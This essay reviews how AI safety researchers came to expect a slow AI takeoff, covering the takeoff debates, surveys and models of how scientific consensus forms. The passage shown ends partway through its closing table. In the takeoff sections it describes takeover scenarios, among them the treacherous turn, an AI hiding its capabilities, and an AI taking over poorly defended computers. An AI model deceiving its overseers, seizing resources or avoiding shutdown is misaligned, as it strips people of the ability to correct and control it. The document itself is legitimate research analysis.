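# Why AI safety researchers came to expect a slow takeoff: arguments, evidence and social causes

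## What was the slow-takeoff view, and what did it replace?

In AI safety research, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will last days to months, usually inside a single project, with little warning in the wider economy. People who expect a slow takeoff think that weaker AI will already have transformed the world before the strongest AI arrives. Early writing on the dangers of advanced AI mostly assumed a fast takeoff. Between about 2015 and 2022, many researchers came to expect a slow one, although nobody had yet built a system that could settle the question.

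### Speed, continuity and timelines

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from human-level to vastly superhuman ability. Progress is continuous if each advance is only a modest step beyond the last. Timelines are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Writers often conflate the three, although a view on one is compatible with a range of views on the others. Someone may expect human-level AI in 2030 and then years of gradual improvement, or no human-level AI until 2080 and then a jump to vastly superhuman ability within a week.

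A takeoff can be continuous and still fast, because a smooth curve can be steep. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, where each spot on the face is only slightly higher than the ones next to it, but the face is still steep enough that you wouldn't want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

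Smooth progress can also feel like a jump to the people living through it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about a benchmark, but the same rate of growth later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year and changes society completely.

Takeoff speed does bear on timelines in one respect, because a slow takeoff means that AI has large effects earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which the word "slow" obscures. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2040. The one who expects a slow takeoff must expect much larger effects from AI in the 2030s, because weaker systems would come first and matter a great deal, while the one who expects a fast takeoff can expect 2039 to be a fairly ordinary year.

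### The older picture

The best-known early argument about takeoff was between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. MIRI, which later became the main institution associated with the fast-takeoff view, collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very rapid, self-driven rise in an AI's abilities.

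Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving tools. The company keeps its improvements to itself, uses each round to speed up the next, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small AI project would be an exception.

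In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that AI would improve rapidly because the system being improved would also be doing the improving. Human researchers improve their technology with brains that stay much the same, whereas an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between holding a bond and reinvesting the interest. With a constant investment, the return grows linearly, *y = mt*. With reinvestment, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, which gives exponential growth, *y = e^(mt)*. When many such loops feed one another, he argued, the process should either die out or accelerate rapidly. Growth at a pace humans could comfortably follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader correctly replied under the post that *m* can take any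 value, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Yudkowsky did not rest his case on the equation, however. He doubted that any mathematics could predict the path in numbers, and made only a qualitative forecast.

Yudkowsky also had reasons for expecting a jump that did not depend on self-improvement. One was overhang, meaning unused resources that someone could suddenly exploit. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so the first program to think well might immediately think very fast. Another was a sudden gain in hardware. He described an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its next improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Every later improvement would run on the larger stock of machines, much as adding uranium to a pile can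 start a chain reaction without any change in the physics. He found some support, which he rated as light, in the fact that human and chimpanzee brains differ much less than the two species' achievements do.

Yudkowsky had a timescale of hours or weeks in mind. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the researcher Steven Byrnes, says that in the typical scenario in this literature, a small team's unimpressive system becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes calls this a "brain in a box in a basement".

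Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the picture most systematically in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Humans supply the effort at first, but past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. If recalcitrance then stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, the equation becomes Yudkowsky's *dy/dt = my*. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought a quicker one more likely.

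Even then, not everyone close to the field accepted this. Katja Grace, who later did much of the historical research on technological jumps, ran an online reading group on the book. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), she listed the case for a relatively fast takeoff among the book's most controversial arguments and wrote that she did not think it held.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, is most responsible for the rival view. His February 2018 blog post "Takeoff Speeds" replaced the loose terms with a test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He argued that takeoff would probably be slow because people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology earlier, and a somewhat worse version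 of very powerful AI would still matter enormously.

An economy that doubles in *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which gives the following rates.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If world output starts at 100, a path that just qualifies as slow reaches 200 after four years and 400 after the fifth. On a fast path, the economy grows at its usual 2.8% for four years, reaches about 112, and then doubles to 224 in the fifth. People on the slow path could see from four years of 19% annual growth that something extraordinary was under way. World output has never grown nearly that fast for four years running, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

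The order of doublings in a slow takeoff does have precedent. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from Grace's research group AI Impacts, uses estimates of world output back to prehistory to look for times when output doubled without having first doubled over a period at most four times as long. It found only two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with probably no doubling in the previous 24,000 years, though the records there are sparse. In every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, a slower doubling of this kind came first. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, while a slow one would continue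 it at an unprecedented pace.

One weakness of the test is that it measures economic output rather than AI's abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was responsible for the AI Impacts page, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that humanity could pass the point of no return before growth speeds up at all. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky had a similar complaint. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until more dangerous systems exist, and a deceptive AI might hide what it can do. In either case, the economic record would show a fast takeoff even if AI had improved quite smoothly.

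Bostrom and Christiano also mean different things by "slow". For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" scenario, in which a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling, would fit better in Bostrom's moderate category. The apparent shift from fast to slow between 2014 and 2018 is therefore partly a change in what people meant by "slow", and the rest is a real disagreement about whether the world will look ordinary just before the strongest systems appear.

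### What the jump had been holding up

The disagreement mattered because the older argument for danger relied at several points on a sudden jump. Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced these points through the published literature in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He found that *Superintelligence* combines a focus on the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) with an assumption of discontinuous progress to conclude that an existential catastrophe is likely.

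Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. This requires the leading system to be far ahead of the next-best system, not just far ahead of humans. Grace's reading group discussed the size of the lead under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), more than three years before "Takeoff Speeds". A project with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano, who took part, pointed out that even this would leave the project with a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars, when the world was producing roughly eighty trillion). A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, but without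 such a change he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

The treacherous turn also depends on the jump. In this scenario, an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and acts on those goals once nobody can stop it. If progress is gradual, less capable systems should attempt the same deception first and do it badly, and people would catch them. The older writers were also pessimistic about trial and error because they expected a jump. After a jump, the first dangerous system has no close predecessors to practise on, so its makers must solve the alignment problem in advance and get it right the first time.

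Alexander explained what this implies for people choosing what to work on. In a fast takeoff, the theory has to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first system controls the outcome. In a slow one, people have time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, but many competing actors influence the outcome and none of them controls it. The slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to work on policy and institutions, and the less important it is to settle every technical detail in advance.

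By 2019 several writers were arguing that AI could be dangerous even without a sudden jump in its capabilities. According to Adamczewski, Christiano and Grace still worried about alignment. In their scenario, companies would deploy slightly misaligned systems throughout the economy, and human values would gradually lose influence over the future. Others pointed to misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values. Adamczewski remarked that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person.

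That remark is suggestive, but it applies to the case for danger in a gradual world. The case for expecting a gradual world is separate, and Christiano had written it out at some length. The change in view was also less sharp than the texts suggest. Both camps expected explosive progress once AI matched humans across the board, and they disagreed mainly about the years before. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Some of those who had worked on the jump scenario probably never thought it likely, only too dangerous to ignore. A researcher could switch from writing about one scenario to the other after a fairly small change of mind.

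### The people involved, and the question

The AI safety field was small, and a few organisations employed or funded much of it. Besides MIRI, these included Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in the period, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it, led it for years and wrote widely read essays on advanced AI. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, were both building the most advanced AI systems and hiring safety researchers. Former OpenAI employees started a third such company, Anthropic, in 2021.

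Perhaps many AI safety researchers came to expect a slow takeoff because Christiano and others had the better arguments, and the steady improvement of ever larger models bore them out. Or the newer researchers' training, employers, funders and trusted colleagues may have made gradual progress the natural thing to believe. Both explanations could hold for the same person. Neither would establish how fast takeoff will be, since a careful argument can still be wrong and a belief can be true even when people hold it for poor reasons.

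## How widely was it held among AI safety researchers?

Nobody appears to have polled AI safety researchers directly on takeoff speed while the slow-takeoff view was spreading. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists the surveys the group knew of that May. Only two were of people working on AI safety or governance, and both were about the risk of catastrophe, with no question about takeoff speed. Surveys of machine-learning researchers in general have included a question about explosive progress after human-level AI since 2016, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Most of the evidence about safety researchers' views on takeoff speed comes from their answers to other questions.

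### What researchers thought would go wrong

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran the more useful of the two surveys in August 2020 and published it the following year. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at safety and governance organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

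Only one of the five scenarios clearly involved a fast takeoff: "superintelligence", in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two others came from Christiano. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence. In the other, many AI systems accidentally acquire a drive for influence and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

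The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed widely, with at least one giving a probability of 70% or more for every scenario. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Scott Alexander, who reported on the full, unpublished paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), concluded that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong.

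It is possible to get a rough limit on belief in fast takeoff from these numbers. By Bayes' theorem,

P(fast | catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe | fast) / P(catastrophe).

If someone thinks a fast takeoff is at least as dangerous as the average future, the last fraction is at least 1, so their probability of a fast takeoff can't exceed its share of the catastrophes. If every catastrophe that follows a fast takeoff falls under the superintelligence scenario, a respondent who gave that scenario 10% should give fast takeoff at most 10%, well below Christiano's one in three. But a fast takeoff could also end in war or misuse. If only a third of fast-takeoff catastrophes fall under the superintelligence scenario, the limit rises to 30%, close to Christiano's figure. The answers are therefore consistent with most respondents expecting a slow takeoff, but they don't show that most did.

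The survey also has the best evidence that opinion had moved. In it, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. But they were recalling their earlier views, and Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents might have come to think other disasters would happen first. A researcher who became more worried about war, for example, would have to lower the share for superintelligence even if their view of takeoff hadn't changed.

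Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the other survey on AI Impacts' list in May 2021. He sent it to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, including some who had recently left OpenAI. Of these, 44 replied, or about 38%. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%, and MIRI staff tended to give much higher numbers than people elsewhere.

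Someone can expect a slow takeoff and still think it will end badly, so the high numbers don't show that respondents expected a fast one, even though that view was centered at MIRI. Respondents' comments described very different scenarios. The one who answered 98% mentioned "instant death", while another, who put both risks at 50%, described governments using AI to replicate large numbers of researchers and so speeding up science.

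### What they said about speed

The closest thing to a poll on takeoff is *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the team gave their views on a list of Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. One argument was that fast gains in capability are likely and may break many safety measures at once. One respondent agreed and expected both AI development and the world to get "very crazy very fast" after roughly human-level AI. Another mostly agreed but added that fast gains need not be discontinuous, and a third doubted that fast gains were likely. The team counted this among the arguments its members disagreed about most.

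Eight people on a DeepMind team broadly agreed that AI would not stop at human level, though one who accepted this rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous. Another mostly disagreed that highly intelligent systems would operate in drastically different conditions from weaker ones, because the claim relied on a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden jump in how widely an AI's abilities apply. The team listed "Will capabilities increase smoothly?" among the questions behind its disagreements. Eight people can't represent the field, or even DeepMind, but they had not settled the question even at a company where gradual progress might seem the obvious assumption.

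FAR.AI's interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reported in *Big Picture AI Safety*, suggest, if anything, that researchers expected a fast takeoff. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and defined a "hard takeoff" as one in which AI able to do AI research would lead to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. Four respondents thought this likely, to varying degrees, and one thought it unlikely. The other twelve did not necessarily disagree with the four, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone.

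Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger, an academic machine-learning researcher, found it highly plausible that the world could go from ordinary disruption to out-of-control superhuman systems in under a month. Cotra, Krueger and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic all saw the point at which AI can do AI research as a critical threshold. All of these interviews took place after the release of ChatGPT, so the same people might have answered differently in 2020.

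Christiano's test appeared in a set of forecasting questions on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. But the question was whether world GDP growth, rather than GDP itself, would double over four years before it doubled over one. Read literally, that is far too easy to satisfy, since growth can double from 2% to 4% in an ordinary recovery from a recession. Most readers who knew the background would have understood what was meant, but the forum's readers are not a defined sample of researchers.

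A correctly worded yes-or-no question could also have given misleading results. After publishing "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but nearly all of this was for worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability for a sudden leap of the kind MIRI described meanwhile fell below 10%. A poll using his test would have shown him moving towards the fast-takeoff camp, even though he had come to think its central claim less likely.

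Forum polls on dates give another indirect measure. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, the median user of the Effective Altruism Forum expected AI to match human experts at intellectual tasks in 2035 and a "singularity" in about 2038, a gap of about three and a half years. The LessWrong medians were 2030 and 2040, a gap of about ten years. But the gap between two medians may differ from the gap any particular voter expected, and many of the voters were probably not researchers.

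### The older view was hardly measured either

There is little survey evidence that fast takeoff was once the consensus. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 participants at a conference on machine intelligence, about 41% of those present. They asked when human-level AI would arrive, who would build it and how good or bad the consequences would be, but not how quickly it would then surpass people.

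Bostrom did ask about this in the next survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents had to assume that machines could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The sample closest to the safety field was the attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, one of them about its risks. Of the 111 attendees, 72 responded, and their median answers were 15% for two years and 90% for thirty.

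A takeoff lasting days to months would fall well inside the two years, so the median attendee gave it a probability of at most 15%. Most attendees did technical work on AI and were not safety researchers as such, but they were engaged enough with the subject to attend. Most of them did not expect the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky had described. The fast-takeoff view may have dominated the literature on AI danger because the few people writing it held that view, rather than because the view was common among people who had thought about advanced AI.

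### Who counts as the field

All of these results depend on whom the organisers chose to ask. This choice can matter a lot, as a dispute over a February 2026 survey shows. The survey covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who consented, but gave no response rate. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The survey had no question about takeoff. For AI able to automate over 90% of jobs, the median year was 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for an even chance, but that gap reflects uncertainty about when such AI will arrive, not how long a takeoff would last.

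One critic objected that the organisers had drawn their guests heavily from one cluster, which they identified with effective altruism and two of its office hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Prominent members of the cluster had written memos urging more attention to AI-enabled human takeovers. The organisers put these memos on the reading list, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

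The organiser accepted that the guests shared certain views, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk, and that some had answered the survey after reading the memos. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading any. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because several other groups also worry about existential risk, including those around MIRI, the Pause AI campaign and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the groups the commenter listed were decently represented.

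The organiser has the stronger argument about the memos. Reading before a conference might change how people rank spending priorities, but it would probably have less effect on a view of takeoff they had held for years. The guest list is a more serious problem, and other samples also depend on who was included. FAR.AI's interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. In Bensinger's survey, MIRI staff made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. If MIRI was about 15% of the field, leaving it out could change the share expecting a fast takeoff by at most 15 percentage points, which could reverse a narrow majority but not a large one.

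Without a good survey, people who describe slow takeoff as the consensus are relying on their impressions of colleagues, and researchers in this field have misjudged their colleagues before. In 2017 Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from too little technical safety research above 10%, but when surveyed later, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger suspected that opinion had shifted in the meantime. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), by the company AE Studio, reported a similar mistake among about 125 alignment researchers recruited through online forums. They generally did not expect human-level AI within five years, but wrongly thought that the rest of the field did.

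### How strong a word is "consensus"?

By 2020, most AI safety researchers probably expected a slow takeoff. This is an inference from one survey on a different question, in which respondents put little weight on the superintelligence scenario and many said they had moved away from it. The survey doesn't show how large the majority was. There is no result on takeoff speed comparable to GovAI's *New Survey*, in which 51 of 92 experts in AI safety and governance responded and broadly agreed on many of the practices that companies building advanced AI should follow.

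The evidence better supports calling gradual progress a common working assumption. The DeepMind team suggested that its own work include better monitoring of capabilities, demonstrations of misalignment, and studies of how systems change as they become more capable. Such work is most useful if dangerous abilities first appear in weaker systems, where people can study them. The team proposed it while still disagreeing about whether progress would be smooth, so researchers may plan around gradual progress without being confident that it will happen.

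Opinion on slow takeoff was also not fully settled within the best-funded cluster. Cotra, who worked for the field's largest funder, expected a transition of as little as several months. It was clearer that influential researchers had stopped expecting a single system to leap ahead of an otherwise ordinary world within days. They could agree on that and still disagree about whether the economy would have four years of extraordinary growth first.

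## How can a consensus built on evidence be told from one built on fashion?

People who cannot check a field's arguments often rely on its consensus, but how much weight that consensus deserves depends on how it formed. Members may agree because they saw good evidence, because they copied one another, because the view suited their careers, or because the people who disagreed left. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have studied all four causes, mostly with examples from medicine and biology, and their work suggests what to look for in any field where opinion has shifted, including AI safety.

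### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can agree on a mistake. An informational cascade begins when someone has seen enough of other people's choices that it makes sense to follow them, whatever their own evidence suggests. That person's choice then reveals nothing about their evidence, so the next person is in the same position and follows too.

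In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad, such as a new theory. Each person has one private clue, which is right two times in three, and can see what everyone before them chose but not their clues. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the theory is good. The first person follows their clue, and so wrongly rejects the theory with probability 1/3. The second person can infer the first person's clue from this choice. If their own clue agrees with it, they reject the theory too. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and they toss a coin. The second person therefore repeats the mistake if their own clue is wrong (1/3), or if it is right but the coin falls the wrong way (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). The probability that both reject the theory is

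1/3 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2/9.

The third person now sees two rejections. These outweigh a single favourable clue, so the third person rejects the theory whatever their own clue is, and so does everyone after them.

By the same reasoning, the first two people both adopt the theory with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/6) = 5/9, which starts a correct cascade. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. The probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore

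(2/9) / (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%. One person with a single clue would be wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of any size does little better than one of its members. If 101 people revealed their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about once in 3,700 times.

An outsider can also use these numbers to work out how strong the agreement is as evidence. One favourable clue is twice as likely if the theory is good as if it is bad, so it doubles the odds that the theory is good. A cascade in favour of the theory is 2.5 times as likely if the theory is good (5/7 against 2/7), so it multiplies the odds by 2.5. Two independent favourable clues would multiply them by four. A cascade of a thousand people is therefore weaker evidence than two people who reached the same view independently.

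The result depends on people seeing one another's choices but not the reasons for them. If everyone could see all the earlier clues, the evidence would accumulate, and a long enough run of contrary clues would change people's behaviour. A field that publishes its data and arguments should therefore be less prone to cascades. But Bikhchandani and colleagues thought science was still vulnerable, because even physicists can examine the evidence for only a few major theories and must otherwise accept what others have decided. They therefore expected a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. In their model, if the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone follows that person at once. If the first person were slightly worse informed than the rest, the second would use their own clue, and everyone from the third person on would do better.

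Economists have tested the model by having volunteers draw marbles from a bag and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Zollman (2025) reports in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that groups waste much of their information, largely as the model predicts. Some people trust their own draw when they would do better to follow the others, which helps those who announce after them. But people also give too much weight to late announcements, which makes cascades worse. Very long cascades may not behave as the theory predicts.

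Cascades are fragile because they rest on the clues of very few people. In the model, one public clue, even one slightly less reliable than a private clue, is enough to make people consult their own evidence again. Opinion can also reverse when nothing relevant has changed. In one of the paper's examples, there was a 5% chance that the right choice had changed, but a more than 9% chance that people would change their behaviour. By contrast, conformity enforced by punishing dissenters usually becomes more robust as more people join.

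The economists' examples include tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 some parts of England had three times the national rate of the operation, and others had half the national rate. The only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion.

### When close communication ends inquiry early

Cascades happen because people can't see one another's evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that sharing all the evidence can also cause mistakes, if people's beliefs determine what they investigate next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he imagined four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it worth testing. The new treatment is better, but each trial has a 40% chance of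 suggesting otherwise, and both do, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Each disappointing result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6. Once the researchers share their results, the most optimistic one's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and all four go back to the old treatment. Further work on that treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

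Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers who each saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's, but they took much longer. A group's success depended more on the total number of connections than on how much influence a few central people had.

This result holds only under certain modelling conditions, which *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines, and the structure of a network matters less when the problem is easier. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that whatever keeps researchers working on different ideas can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it. Zollman has since written that there is no general answer to whether more connections help. A close-knit field is therefore not necessarily mistaken, but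 a useful check is whether anyone kept testing the alternative after most people gave it up.

### Bandwagons

Neither model includes careers or budgets. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied their effects on American cancer research in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), using interviews, documents and laboratory observation. She examined the rise of the oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. The National Institutes of Health first counted oncogene projects separately in 1983, when it spent $5.5 million on 54 of them. By 1987 it was spending $103.2 million on 648.

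Fujimura argued that the oncogene theory spread so quickly because it came with standard methods. During the 1970s, molecular biologists learned to recombine, copy and sequence DNA. By the early 1980s, a laboratory could buy the materials, follow a published manual and order samples of the genes it wanted to study. The theory gave researchers a reason to study particular genes and a way to interpret the results. The theory and the methods produced what Fujimura called "doable" problems, which a laboratory could solve with the staff and money it had, and quickly enough to publish before the next grant application.

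Different groups had different reasons to join. Biologists who studied tumour viruses had faced criticism for contributing little to research on human cancer, and oncogenes gave them a way to contribute. Molecular biologists gained entry to a well-funded field. The director of the National Cancer Institute used oncogenes to justify almost $1 billion of past spending on virus research, and found them easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. A graduate student who had been working on immunology recalled a professor saying, "There's the funding, go for it." Fujimura concluded that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

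The evidence also mattered. Two separate lines of research, one on viruses and one on transferring genes between cells, had led to the same class of genes, and researchers were excited to ask questions that no earlier method could answer. Fujimura's account does not show how many would have joined without the money.

A bandwagon also affects later evidence. As money and recruits move to one approach, findings that support it accumulate faster than findings that support its rivals, even if the rivals are equally promising. The National Cancer Institute's director acknowledged in 1983 that expanding oncogene research would mean cutting other work. Chemotherapy research had already shrunk by about 30% in six years, though he gave scientific reasons for this. A later comparison of the oncogene and chemotherapy literatures would partly reflect how much money and work each had received.

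"Fashion" is a less damning word than it sounds. In *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, Barber thought people overemphasized the word's negative side, and traced fashions in science to new ideas, methods, access, recruits, funds and posts, and to the social problems of the time. Only some of these are good reasons to change one's mind.

### When does agreement indicate knowledge?

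The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from experts' agreement on it when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The experts might instead have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch, or they might share a bias, have misleading evidence, or have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. For example, in a 1956 report on radiation, leading American geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

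Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, had argued that a second person's agreement with a claim adds weight to it only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who would believe anything their guru told them add no weight to the guru's opinion. Miller thought this requirement of independence was too simple, because scientists often reach better conclusions by relying on and criticising one another's results.

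Aviezer Tucker argued that a consensus indicates knowledge if many people hold it, nobody coerced them, and they share no interest or bias that could explain their agreement. Miller objected that different biases sometimes push people the same way, a possibility Miriam Solomon had raised. For example, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers and rejected the correct explanation, which was bacteria. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to get the theory taken seriously.

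Miller proposed three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. First, the experts must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. People who all predict a "slow" takeoff but mean different things by it do not fully meet this condition. Second, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the view. Third, the people who hold it must be socially diverse.

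To show why diversity matters separately, Miller imagined that many different kinds of studies had found passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turned out to have funded them all. The studies would be just as varied, but an outsider would have much less reason to trust their agreement.

Small fields have trouble meeting such conditions. In a passage quoted by the blog Vridar (2025), Tucker wrote that a consensus of hundreds of people is usually large enough if they work in different places, institutions and professions. When only a handful of experts can judge a question, they may well have knowledge, but an outsider can't infer this from their agreement. The outsider has to follow their reasoning.

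### Changes in who belongs

The average opinion in a field can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 members hold an old view. If 100 more people join and only 10 of them hold that view, support for it falls from 80% to 45%.

Established figures can affect who enters a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders, who had not collaborated with the researcher, published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. In the working-paper version, which covered 452 deaths, the number of articles by outsiders rose by 8.6% on average.

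A scientist's death does not change the evidence about cells or genes, so the study is good evidence that a leading figure's presence had kept some people out of the field. The study suggests that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a field's leadership while its star was alive. But it measured who published rather than what researchers believed, and an average rise of 8.6% hardly shows that stars usually control what their fields think.

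### Five tests

These studies suggest five questions to ask about a change in opinion.

| Question | What one would expect if evidence drove the change | What one would expect if fashion drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Did belief move when the evidence did? | Opinion shifts after new results or arguments appear | Opinion shifts without them, or after a prominent person's endorsement |
| Did people have independent grounds? | Many people can give reasons they have checked | Most people rely on the same few authorities |
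| Was dissent costly? | Critics keep their jobs, funding and audience | Critics lose these or keep quiet |
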